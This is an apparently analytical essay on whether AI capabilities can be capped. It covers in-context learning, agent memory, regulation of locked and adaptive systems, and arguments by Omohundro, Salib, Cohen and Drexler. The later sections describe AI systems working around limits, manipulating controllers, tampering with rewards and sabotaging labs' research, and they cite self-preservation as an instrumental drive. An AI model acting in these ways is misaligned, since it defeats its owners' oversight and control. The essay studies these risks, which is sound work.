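Suppose a chemist pastes two results into the assistant's context window and asks a question about them. One milliliter of an acid took 2 milliliters of alkali to neutralize, and 2 milliliters took 4. How much alkali will 3 milliliters need? A statistician might assume a rule *y* = *wx*, where *x* is the amount of acid and *y* the amount of alkali, and look for the *w* that fits the results best. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, starts with a guess and moves it in small steps that reduce the error. With *N* examples, one step changes *w* by

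Δ*w* = (η/*N*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *wx*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ,

where η sets the size of the step. If *w* starts at 0, the prediction for a new amount *x* after one step is

Δ*w* · *x* = (η/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ*x*).

An attention layer in a transformer can compute the right-hand side without storing *w*. It multiplies the question's input *x* by each example's input *x*ᵢ, then adds up the examples' answers *y*ᵢ, weighted by these products.

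With η = 0.2, the first layer predicts 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3 milliliters. It also predicts the answers for the two examples, subtracts these predictions from the actual answers, and passes on the remainders, which are 1 milliliter for the first and 2 for the second. The second layer uses these remainders to add 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5 milliliters, and a third adds 0.75. The prediction rises from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25, and with more layers it would approach the right answer, 6. The network has fitted a rule to the chemist's results without changing any of its weights.

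Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues gave this account in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). They proved that suitable weights for such a layer exist, then checked whether ordinary training finds them. They trained a one-layer network on random rules with ten inputs, gave it ten examples of each rule, and never used the same rule twice. Apart from a difference in scale, the trained weights matched the ones they had built by hand. Five-layer networks did better than five steps of plain gradient descent, because training had found an improved version of the method.

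Most of these experiments used a simplified form of attention, and all used small networks and simple tasks. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their account to explain only a limited part of what large models do. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a faster method than gradient descent, one that uses both the slope of the error and how that slope changes. *From Words to Numbers* (2024), a study of how GPT-4 and Claude 3 fit numerical rules to examples in a prompt, says it is debated whether such models use gradient descent.

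A more general result doesn't depend on which method the network uses. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed in *Learning without training* that adding text before a question has the same effect on the output of a transformer block (an attention layer followed by a small network with its own weights) as leaving the text out and slightly changing the weights, where the text determines the change. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the proof to blocks more like those in real models, though they tested it only on simple numerical tasks.

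In this sense, a prompt retrains the network while the prompt lasts, and freezing the weights only ensures that the original ones return afterward. The equivalence also holds for useless text, so a designer can't use it to determine how much a model can learn this way.

### A language from a grammar book

The best-known test of how much a frozen model can learn from one prompt used Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. In 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a Kalamang grammar manual and asked it to translate from English into the language. Pichai and Hassabis reported in *Our next-generation model* that the model translated about as well as a person who had learned from the same material.

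Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, examined which part of the book the model had learned from. They point out that the original test sentences were few, short and easy, and that the comparison with a person was flawed. They gave different parts of the book to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model, and scored its translations out of 100 by how closely their words and letters matched a reference translation.

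| What the prompt contained | Score, English into Kalamang |
|---|---|
| No Kalamang | 11.0 |
| The book's explanations of grammar | 22.6 |
| A word list | 29.1 |
| The book's translated words and sentences | 30.8 |
| The whole book | 34.4 |
| The whole book, the word list and 400 more sentences | 43.7 |

The translated examples make up less than a fifth of the book but account for most of the gain. Aycock and colleagues found that they could predict a prompt's score from how many of the test's words it contained, and that the explanations added nothing significant. They found no evidence that the model could use grammar rules to translate, although a list of the language's general features helped it a little with other tasks, such as telling a correct sentence from a scrambled one.

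The researchers also retrained a small translation model on the book's sentences, which took an hour on one chip. It scored 34.2 for translation into Kalamang, almost the same as the frozen Gemini with the whole book in its prompt. Freezing the weights would therefore not have kept Gemini from learning to translate into Kalamang, since the book was about as useful in the prompt as in the training data. Gemini did better than the small model at translating from Kalamang into English.

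This goes well beyond O'Brien and colleagues' open-book exam. A model that learns from examples but not from explanations is still limited, but that limit would do little to prevent misuse of a chemistry assistant, because a recipe is a worked example. Designers also cannot count on a weakness of 2024 models to persist.

### Memory outside the weights

A grammar book in a prompt is gone when the conversation ends. For the system to keep improving, something has to store what it learned. Much current research on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps) is about how to do this without changing the weights. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of this work, describes memory as what turns "a stateless text generator into a genuinely adaptive agent".

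*Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026) sets out the usual arrangement. Let *m*ₜ be the agent's store of notes before task number *t*. The software searches the store for notes relevant to the task and puts them in the prompt. The frozen model does the task. Then the software draws a lesson from the attempt and from any feedback, and adds it to the store:

*m*ₜ₊₁ = Update(*m*ₜ, lesson from task *t*).

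If the chemistry assistant recommends a solvent and the laboratory reports that it dissolved the plastic container, the software could save a note about that plastic. Next month the assistant would recommend something else, having learned without any change to its weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes several projects that treat documents about skills as the trainable part of a frozen agent. The paper treats the agent's memory the same way and examines whether feedback from ordinary work is enough for the agent to learn from.

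It isn't yet clear how well this works. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that models often don't turn individual experiences into reliable general lessons, and that notes can get worse as a model keeps rewriting them. Agents that could choose whether to keep, delete or combine their records of past puzzles mostly kept the originals, and did better than agents that had to combine them. The right note also gets harder to find as the store grows, so an agent may in effect forget something it still has saved.

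*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can in principle go on learning without any change to its weights, but regards it as an open question whether memory produces genuine learning in practice. To measure this directly, it proposes giving the same task to two copies of an agent, one with its accumulated memory and one with its memory reset. The difference in their performance is what the agent has gained from experience.

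This comparison can also test a system that is meant not to learn. If the system carries nothing over, the difference should be zero, apart from chance, for every task and every possible history.

### What a non-learning system requires

Freezing the weights isn't enough to pass that test. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists four places where an agent's experience can persist: the text of the prompt, internal calculations that the software saves for reuse, external files and databases, and any weights that change after release. Freezing the weights rules out only the last. A non-learning system also needs a fixed program, a limit on input length, and a memory that the software wipes after each use.

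The program includes everything around the network, such as the search software and the hidden instructions that many companies put at the start of every prompt. If an engineer improves those instructions each week in response to complaints, the program isn't fixed. Drexler's checkpoints were a way to meet the memory condition, since every job would start from the same saved copy.

An assistant that can send email or edit a web page may also use these as memory, leaving information there and finding it again in a later job. A user can do the same by copying yesterday's answers into today's request, or by writing a program that keeps notes and sends the assistant a long series of questions. A frozen model with a large enough external memory can run any program, even if the memory belongs to the user. The company can then truthfully describe its assistant as a non-learning system, even though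 the assistant has become part of a larger system that learns.

With those exceptions, a non-learning system has a ceiling in principle. Suppose its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and its context window holds a million, the length that Google was offering to some developers in 2024. The number of possible inputs is then about

100,000¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Someone with unlimited time and paper could list every possible request and write the system's answer beside each. If the software picks tokens at random, each row would instead hold the probabilities of the possible answers. The table would include everything the system could ever do. Experience *E* affects P(*E*, *T*₀), the system's performance after *E* with its original tools, only if it fits into a single request. The highest value of P is therefore the best that any row achieves, and it does not change over time.

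A system that learns can be finite too. An assistant with a terabyte of notes has only finitely many states, and if it handles at most a million requests before its owners retire it, a much longer table could list its answer after every possible history of requests. The advantage of the non-learning system is that its test results stay valid.

Suppose that testers send the assistant 10,000 requests, chosen at random from the kinds that customers send, and it gives dangerous help in none of them. If it gave such help in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of this result would be

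(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰,

which is less than 5 percent when *p* is above 0.0003. The testers can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000. For a non-learning assistant, this is as true on its last day of use as on its first, as long as customers keep asking the same kinds of questions. For an assistant that takes notes, it applies only to the notes it had during the test.

Random requests are a poor guide to what a determined attacker will find, though. The attacker is looking for the best row in the table, and we learn very little about that row by sampling 10,000 rows out of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

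### A ceiling that is fixed but high

A program can be strong at chess without being able to learn. The strongest chess engines beat every human player without learning anything during play. If an engine's owner clears its memory between games, it starts its thousandth game with the same program as its first. Chess has a finite number of positions, so a complete table of best moves must exist. Programmers have worked out how every position with up to seven pieces ends under perfect play, but the full table is far too large to compute.

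A chess engine cannot explain how to make a bomb, because it accepts only positions and returns only moves. We can tell this without examining its table of positions and moves. This limit comes from the form of the engine's answers, so it would still hold if the engine learned from every game. A language model can answer with any text, so the form of its answers rules out very little.

For a language model, the ceiling is also hard to find because better prompts and tools keep revealing capabilities that testers had missed. Davidson, Denain and colleagues tried to measure this effect in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). If a model trained with *C* FLOP reaches some score using a technique, and a model without the technique would need *C*′ FLOP of training to reach the same score, they call *C*′/*C* the compute-equivalent gain.

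Most of the techniques they examined had a gain of more than 5, and several had a gain of more than 20. Some involve a little extra training, usually less than 1 percent of the original amount, but others leave the weights untouched:

- A few solved examples in the prompt were worth a gain of more than 26 on one set of language tests, and less on others.
- Asking the model to reason step by step was worth more than 9 on many tests and made each answer about 10 times as expensive.
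- Software that lets a model try several approaches, criticize its attempts and learn from them was worth more than 10 on a programming test and made each answer about 80 times as expensive.

A 20-fold increase in training compute adds about 0.5 points under the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, or roughly half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Testers who used only plain questions could therefore greatly underestimate a frozen model. The comparison is rough, because a technique often helps with one kind of task, while more training compute tends to help with many. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers, did no experiments themselves, and place little confidence in any single estimate.

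They also don't know how much the techniques would add together, or whether the gains grow with model size. An experiment by He and colleagues, which erased models' chains of thought, shows that the same weights can perform very differently depending on how the software uses them, although those models had learned to rely on a chain.

Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, where developers would start taking precautions at a level of ability below the one they consider dangerous. This makes sense for a frozen model, but nobody can say how wide the buffer should be without knowing which techniques people will invent after release. The owners of a model whose weights were frozen in 2020 could still have used every prompting method that researchers discovered later.

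### Rules for locked and adaptive systems

Regulators of medical devices and other products have dealt with the difference between fixed and learning systems for several years. In the United States, the maker of a medical device usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. Ketryx's *A Complete Guide to the FDA's AI/ML Guidance for Medical Devices* explains that a "locked" algorithm stays the same after deployment, while an "adaptive" one changes in response to new data. Adaptive devices are a problem for the FDA because the device patients encounter next year may differ from the one the FDA reviewed.

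The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, described in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The maker submits the plan with its first application. The plan should describe the changes the maker intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) notes that such plans may be especially useful for devices designed to evolve. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker doesn't need to file a new application for each change it covers, but some changes still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

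Suppose a program marks possible fractures on X-rays, and its maker wants to retrain it every three months on new images. The plan could specify where the images will come from, which test each new version must pass, and what might go wrong for patients. If the maker later wants the program to look for tumors too, it would probably have to apply again.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to the systems it classifies as high-risk. These must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, and must be assessed again after any substantial modification. Under Recital 128 (European Commission's AI Act site), changes in a system that continues to "learn" after its release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them in the original check. Article 43.4 (myctrl.tools edition) also requires the provider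 to describe these changes in the system's technical documentation.

The recital explains learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which describes behavior and doesn't mention weights. An agent with frozen weights and a growing file of notes would therefore seem to count as a system that continues to learn, though a court might disagree. Its maker could be tempted to claim that it does not continue to learn, based on the usual description of a locked algorithm.

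Aviation has started with the simpler case of models that finish learning before they are installed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper with guidance on the first two of its three levels of machine learning applications, in which the AI assists people or works with them. Industry groups are writing a technical standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which will initially focus on offline supervised learning, where engineers train a model on labeled examples before it goes into an aircraft. Inspectors can then examine the finished model. A system that learned in flight would need evidence about every version it might become.

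Fixed behavior makes approval possible because the system that was tested behaves the same way as the one in use, but approval is still difficult. Engineers normally check that their tests have run every part of a program, since an untested part may contain a fault. In a neural network, nearly every unit takes part in every calculation, so engineers can achieve complete coverage with a single test and still learn almost nothing. They also have to confirm that the network behaves the same way on the small computer in the aircraft as it did on the large one used to train it.

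These rules offer some support for the idea that a learning system can have a limit. The FDA and the AI Act both allow a product to keep learning within a range that its maker has described and justified in advance. But such rules are mainly meant to prevent a product from getting worse at its job or being used for a different job without a new check, while a capability cap is meant to prevent it from getting better at something nobody wanted. The fracture program's maker can test each new version on X-rays because the program's purpose is clear. For a chemistry assistant, a similar plan would have to list the abilities that no version may acquire and include tests that reliably detect them.

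### What a system loses when it can't learn

A locked product becomes outdated when the world around it changes. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied programs at Bosch that predict when machines will need maintenance. The data covered five years and 25 product configurations, and a program that had learned about the early configurations had to keep up with the new ones. The best methods learned from each new configuration while preserving what they had learned about the old ones, and they reduced indicators of maintenance cost by more than 40 percent compared with the alternatives. Most of those alternatives also learned, but less well, so the figure doesn't measure the full cost of freezing a program, but it shows that a company can lose a lot of money just by updating its programs badly.

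A frozen language model has no information about events after its training. In November 2026, Inc. Russia reported on Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology for adding facts to a finished model with a modest amount of further training. The researchers invented elections, disasters and football results for the years 2030 to 2035, so that no model could have been trained on them before. After training with Synapse, a Gemma 3 model answered 79 percent of questions about these events correctly, compared with 54 percent for a rival method. For exact figures, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, looking up the answer in a database worked better than retraining.

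A company can replace some of the lost learning with a reference library. The chemistry assistant could look up today's prices and safety rules and forget them afterward, and it would remain a non-learning system if the library never changed. If other people keep the library up to date, the assistant gains new abilities whenever they add something useful. It is then limited only by what the library contains, and that is a limit on access rather than a cap on capabilities.

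Looking things up doesn't help a system learn from its own mistakes. An assistant with no memory will recommend the same unsuitable solvent to the same laboratory every week until somebody corrects it in the prompt. This hardly matters for short, separate questions, but in a year-long research project the chemists would have to keep the assistant's notes for it and decide each morning which to paste in. That is tedious and brings back much of the learning that the company wanted to stop, although the chemists can at least see what the assistant is learning from.

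### Learning one level up

Most companies would replace an outdated model by training a new one and freezing that. Snowflake, a data company, publishes a guide to automating this process. In its example, a model decides on 400 credit applications a week. The model in use, known as the champion, was trained on ten weeks of applications. The software then trains a challenger on a more recent ten weeks and tests both on four weeks of applications that neither has seen. If the challenger is significantly better, it becomes the new champion, and the cycle can start again.

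Neither model learns anything while it is in use. The lending service learns all the same, because its decisions improve through experience. Let *M*ₖ be the *k*th frozen model and *D*ₖ the records that the company collects while *M*ₖ is in use. Then

*M*ₖ₊₁ = Train(*M*ₖ, *D*ₖ),

which has the same form as the rule for updating an agent's notes. The weights of successive models have taken over the role of the notes, and the updates simply come less often. If a company trains each model from scratch, *M*ₖ drops out of the formula but the records still carry its experience forward.

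The same is true of the chemistry assistant if the company collects a year of conversations, finds the questions whose answers left customers unhappy, and trains a second version to answer them better. Each version has its own table of answers and its own ceiling, and the second ceiling can be higher than the first even if both versions are frozen. To cap the series, the company would need a limit that applies to every version it trains, which is as hard to design as a cap on a single system that learns continuously.

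Freezing still has some practical value here, because testers can examine a finished version before anyone uses it, and the company can return to the previous version if the new one turns out badly. A system that changes its own weights every day is much harder to restore, since a mistake from March may have affected everything it learned in April. People can also decide not to release a new version, although in Snowflake's example the software makes that decision.

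The rules differ in how much of this outer loop they cover. The AI Act, in the text of Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. It therefore regulates the models the loop produces more than the loop itself. An FDA change plan comes closer to regulating the loop, because it covers how the maker will produce later versions.

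The protection either kind of rule gives depends partly on the time between versions. A company that retrains once a year can spend months testing each model, while one that retrains every night has only a few hours. If a company retrained after every request, each model would still be frozen while in use, but the service would be an ordinary adaptive system.

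## Whether the system or its makers will remove the limit

A company that retrains its assistant every night could leave out the data filter one night, and nothing in the assistant's design would prevent it. A limit may not last once somebody has a reason to remove it. That could be the maker, a user with a copy of the program, or the system itself, if it is capable enough and the limit gets in the way of its goal.

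### Why a system might work around its limit

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that nearly any goal gives an AI system a reason to become more capable. He was describing systems that predict the results of their possible actions and choose the action most likely to achieve their goal. Such a system could change its own software or hardware, and an improvement would help with everything it does afterward.

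Suppose that an AI agent has the goal of finding new solvents, finds 10 a year, and has ten years to work. It could spend the first year rewriting itself to work twice as fast. Without the rewriting it would find 100 solvents, and with it 9 × 20 = 180. In general, if *T* years remain, the rewriting takes *d* years, and it multiplies the agent's speed by *g*, then rewriting pays when

*g*(*T* − *d*) > *T*.

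With *T* = 10 and *d* = 1, rewriting itself helps the agent achieve its goal if *g* is above about 1.11. The same calculation applies to an agent that makes paper clips, and nobody has to give either agent the goal of improving itself. But if an agent's goal covers only today's work, a rewrite that takes a year won't help it achieve that goal, however large *g* is.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation of the paper, Omohundro considered and rejected ways to prevent self-improvement. Engineers could put the system's code behind barriers in the operating system, but a system that would benefit from changing its code would treat the barriers as problems to solve. They could give the system a revulsion against changing its code, but it could then build a separate agent to do the forbidden computations, or add a layer of software on top of its code and improve only that layer.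 A frozen language model with an external memory can already add such a layer, since it can run programs stored in the memory. Omohundro called preventing self-improvement "a hopeless task" and thought people should concentrate on making self-improving systems behave well.

Some ways around the limit don't involve the system's code. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) mentions manipulating the person in control, exploiting the limitations of the hardware, and influencing the development of a future AI. The basic argument that self-improvement helps with almost any goal is still current. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes it, and lists self-preservation and control over the environment as useful in the same way.

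If Omohundro is right, a cap can't be the only safeguard on a very capable system, because the system would have a reason to defeat it. The designers would also need to give the system goals that don't lead it to get around the cap. In Bostrom's terms, capability control would then depend on motivation selection. A cap would lose much of its appeal, which was that the owners wouldn't need to know the system's goals.

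The argument is weaker against some limits than others. A perceptron can't plan an escape, and motivation wouldn't help a superintelligence guess the results of 20 coin flips. Some unusual goals also give a system no reason to improve. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists using as few resources as possible and being as unintelligent as possible, though a system with the second goal would have little use. Omohundro was reasoning about powerful goal-seekers, and a chemistry assistant that answers one question and stops may not resemble one.

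### Salib's reply

Omohundro recognized that self-modification is risky for the system, since a change that slightly altered its goals could make it work against its current goals forever. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) compares this to a brain implant that would raise your IQ but make you want to kill your loved ones. Omohundro concluded that an AI would take care to keep its goals while improving itself.

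In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) doubts that an AI would want to make itself more capable. He accepts the usual reasons for people to fear a more capable AI: it could have almost any goal, most goals give it a reason to seek power, and nobody knows how to align it with the goals its makers intend. He argues that an AI has the same reasons to fear a more capable successor, even one it creates by modifying itself.

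Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a better version of itself. If each machine is rewarded only for the clips it makes, the two will compete for the same steel. Giving them a shared reward might not help, because training can produce a goal that differs from the one the reward was meant to teach. The first AI may have come to value bending metal because that used to earn it rewards. Its successor might find that casting clips is more efficient and come to value casting instead, which the first AI would consider a waste of metal.

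In one experiment, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Chests outnumbered keys during training, so every key the AI collected could open a chest. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys, although half of them were useless.

Salib argues that whether an AI would refrain from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognizing the risk from a successor, improving itself, and aligning the improved version with its own goals.

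| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognize, align, improve | Waits until it has all three abilities | Low |
| Improve, recognize, align | Improves for a while, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognize | Improves without stopping | High |
| Align, then the other two in either order | Improves without stopping as soon as it can | High |

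Salib considers the first order by far the most likely because it runs from the easiest ability to the hardest. Most people can understand the risk, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it.

A cap could change this order. To recognize the risk, an AI must know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. If a company removes all texts about computing so that its assistant can't improve itself, the company will probably also remove most discussions of that risk. If a user then pastes in a manual on training neural networks, the assistant may regain the ability to improve itself but not the knowledge of the risk, which would move it from the first row of the table to the third.

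Removing a limit may also be much easier than the self-improvement Salib has in mind, which requires research beyond the state of the art. A system on deliberately slow hardware only needs access to a faster computer, and one whose software wipes its memory only needs somewhere else to keep notes. Running faster wouldn't change the system's weights, so its goals would probably stay the same. Salib agrees that better hardware would be a relatively low-risk improvement for an AI, but he argues that the AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people could notice, and that a mind running at a very different speed might develop new goals. Renting computers is much less conspicuous than building a factory, though, so the fear he describes seems to offer little protection for limits on computing power.

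A capped system would probably be unable to align a successor, and on Salib's account this should make it wait. But a system might take the risk anyway. Suppose that it expects to achieve 1 unit of its goal if it stays as it is. An improved version would achieve *g* units if it kept the same goal, which has probability *q*, and nothing otherwise. A system that maximizes its expected result will then improve itself when

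*qg* > 1.

If improvement would multiply a system's results by 10, the system should go ahead at any *q* above 0.1. If it expects its owners to replace it soon, it has even less to lose. The gamble is less attractive for a system with a modest goal, such as making exactly 100 paper clips, because improvement can't multiply its results by much when it would probably succeed anyway. Salib's argument therefore depends on how much a system stands to gain as well as on how hard alignment is.

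He also suggests that a few AIs might cooperate to stop people from building better ones, for example by corrupting a laboratory's data or adding bugs to its code. He presents this as something that might save people from superintelligence. A capped system that did this would stay within its limit, but it would be sabotaging its owners' research.

### An agent with nothing to gain outside the room

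Designers could instead give a system goals that end soon, so that it has no time to benefit from gaining power. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed such an agent on paper. It is a reinforcement learner, a program that learns to choose the actions that bring it the most reward, and it works in episodes:

1. A human operator enters a room with the computer, and the door locks. The room blocks every known way for information to get out.
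2. The agent prints text on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1, and they continue like this for a set number of turns.
3. The operator can press a button to leave early, but the computer then gives the agent a reward of 0 for every remaining turn before the door opens.
4. The next episode starts only when an operator comes back and the door locks again.

The agent chooses actions to maximize its reward in the current episode only. It can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all of that reward. It would therefore gain nothing by taking over the world, even if it knew how.

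The design does not limit the agent's intelligence. A human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, but less often as the agent learns. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent will eventually earn at least as much reward as the mentor would, and they expect it to do far better. They suggest that with enough data about cancer from the operator, the agent could propose groundbreaking research even if the mentor wasn't particularly good at studying the disease.

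The agent has to learn where its rewards come from. It might conclude that its reward is the number the operator types, or that it is the number stored in the computer's memory. The two theories fit the evidence equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. An agent that believed the second might try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would change the stored number.

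To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make the agent favor theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that needs ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β lies between 0 and 1. If β is one half, 20 extra cells divide a theory's starting weight by 2²⁰, or about a million. A theory that follows events outside the room during the episode should need more cells than one that follows only the room.

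Their safety theorem concerns what the agent eventually believes. In a "benign" theory, the agent's actions can't influence the rewards of the current episode through anything that happens outside. The theorem says that by making β small enough, designers can bring the probability as close to 1 as they like that, from some episode onward, the agent always plans with a benign theory. The proof relies on several assumptions:

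- The agent's list of theories includes the true one. This requires such a long list, and such detailed simulations of the world, that no real computer could run the agent.
- Any theory that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory than the true one. The evidence for this is indirect. Among the better programs on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning, those for larger environments used more memory.
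- Nobody tampers with the computer, and the room really is sealed.

The theorem also doesn't establish when the safe period will begin. For the time before it, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

Even if all the assumptions hold, this design doesn't cap the agent's capabilities. The agent would have no reason to seek outside power, but it might still be able to. It could also tell the operator how to make an explosive if he rewarded it for that, and he could then leave with the recipe. It might give him convincing answers instead of correct ones, a problem that Cohen and colleagues think people can safely work on by trial and error. If somebody changed the program to count rewards over many years, the agent would again have a reason to seek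 power.

### Improvement spread over many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI can keep improving without any system that improves itself. AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as designing training algorithms, searching for better network layouts and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task with bounded resources and time. Some of these services would develop new ones whenever people wanted an ability the collection lacked.

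Drexler thinks this arrangement largely avoids the goals that worried Omohundro. A translation service that tried to gain power or more hardware would only get worse at delivering translations on time. The translation service doesn't have to learn, because a separate service can train the next version on the experience of every copy.

But a limit on each service doesn't cap the whole collection. Let *S*ₜ be the set of services at time *t*. Then

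*S*ₜ₊₁ = *S*ₜ ∪ Develop(*S*ₜ),

where Develop stands for whatever new services the existing ones can build. Every service can have its own permanent ceiling while the set keeps gaining services with higher ones. Drexler says as much himself. He expects the pace of development to be easy to control but to have "no obvious limits".

The existing services could also exceed their individual limits when combined, as the perceptron did when given a multiplier. Suppose one service predicts how much energy a reaction releases, another plans laboratory procedures, and a third finds suppliers. Even if each failed an exam on making explosives, a person who passed messages among them might get a usable recipe.

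Drexler's proposal is better understood as an alternative to a cap. The abilities of his collection of services depend on which ones people choose to develop and release, so the protection comes from how people use the collection. He argues that supervision needn't slow progress, because basic research can run quickly with little guidance while people oversee the applications. He also accepts that the services could empower bad actors and make it easier to build dangerous agents.

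It is less certain whether companies will choose this arrangement. Drexler thought that self-transforming agents would be harder to build than services and no more useful. Yet many researchers now work on agents that carry lessons from one task to the next, so at least some developers see value in combining learning and action in one system. Such an agent can still have a bounded task, but it is closer to the self-transforming agents that Drexler thought unnecessary.

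### Why people might remove the limit

Even if a system never resists its limit, its owners can change the limit. Anyone who has the system's code can change or delete the rule that ends an episode, the command that wipes an assistant's memory, or the maximum number of tokens it may write. Knowledge missing from the weights is harder to add, because somebody has to collect the right texts and train the model on them, but the maker usually has the texts, computers and staff to do this.

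Competition can make removal profitable. Suppose that two rival companies sell capped systems, and each must decide whether to keep its cap. Salib notes that arms races usually resemble what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, but that AI development may be closer to a stag hunt. The following numbers, chosen for illustration, show what one company gains in each game:

| Game | Its choice | Rival keeps its cap | Rival removes its cap |
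|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Keep | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Remove | 4 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | Keep | 4 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Remove | 3 | 1 |

If two rival companies face a prisoner's dilemma over their caps, each does better by removing its cap whatever the other does. Both therefore remove their caps and get a payoff of 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept them. A fine of more than 1 for removing a cap would make keeping it the better choice, if somebody could enforce the fine.

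In the stag hunt, an uncapped system is dangerous enough that a company would rather keep its cap if its rival does too. Let *p* be the probability that the rival keeps its cap. Keeping the cap is worth 4*p* on average, and removing it is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*, so the company should keep its cap if *p* is greater than one half. If inspectors could confirm that both caps were in place, the companies might keep them without any fines.

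The pressure to remove a limit also depends on how many customers a company loses by keeping it. The company with the chemistry assistant loses hardly any by leaving out explosives, but a limit on memory, training compute or learning ability makes a product worse at nearly everything, so a company could win customers in every field by removing it. Drexler titled one of his sections "Competitive AI capabilities will not be boxed". Salib observed in 2024 that leading American companies kept improving their systems despite calls for a pause, and that one of their main justifications was that competitors in China would continue anyway.

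### Capped systems that help to build uncapped ones

A company can also defeat a cap's purpose without changing the cap, by using the capped system to build another system. AI systems already do part of the work of AI research. Drexler pointed out in 2019 that developers used them to search for network layouts and training settings. Language models have since helped with research on capping, including the filters built by O'Brien and colleagues and by Rathi and Radford, and they generate training data for newer models.

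The remaining human work matters more and more as the AI systems' share grows. If AI systems take over a fraction *f* of the researchers' work and do it in almost no time, research could become at most

1/(1 − *f*)

times as fast. That is twice as fast when *f* is 50 percent and ten times as fast when it is 90 percent. The actual gain would be smaller, because experiments still need time on computers and somebody has to check the results.

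In this formula, *f* must be a share of the researchers' time, but a company may be measuring something else when it reports how much its AI systems do. If programming takes a fifth of the researchers' week, a company could truthfully claim that AI writes all of its code, even though its research would be at most 1.25 times as fast. Outsiders would also struggle to check such a claim, because it concerns work inside the company.

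Suppose the chemistry assistant knows nothing about explosives and has no way to learn about them, but is a good programmer. A user asks it to write the software for training a new chemistry model, then trains that model on unfiltered text. The assistant has stayed within its limit, so P(*E*, *T*₀) ≤ *c* still holds for it, but the new model has no such limit.

Neither Salib's argument nor the sealed room rules out people using an AI system to build a dangerous one. Salib limits his argument to systems with some awareness of their own goals. He excludes tools that people use to improve AI, and calls the possibility of such tools "a serious danger". Cohen and colleagues' agent wouldn't seek power for itself, but it would have no reason to refuse if the operator rewarded it for designing an agent that did.

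To keep a capped system from helping people build a new model without the cap, developers would have to restrict its knowledge of AI research as well as explosives. But training a neural network takes much of the same programming and statistics as ordinary work, so it would be hard to remove that ability and keep the assistant useful. Developers could at least measure the problem with an uplift study that compares how long a team takes to build a new model with and without the capped system's help.
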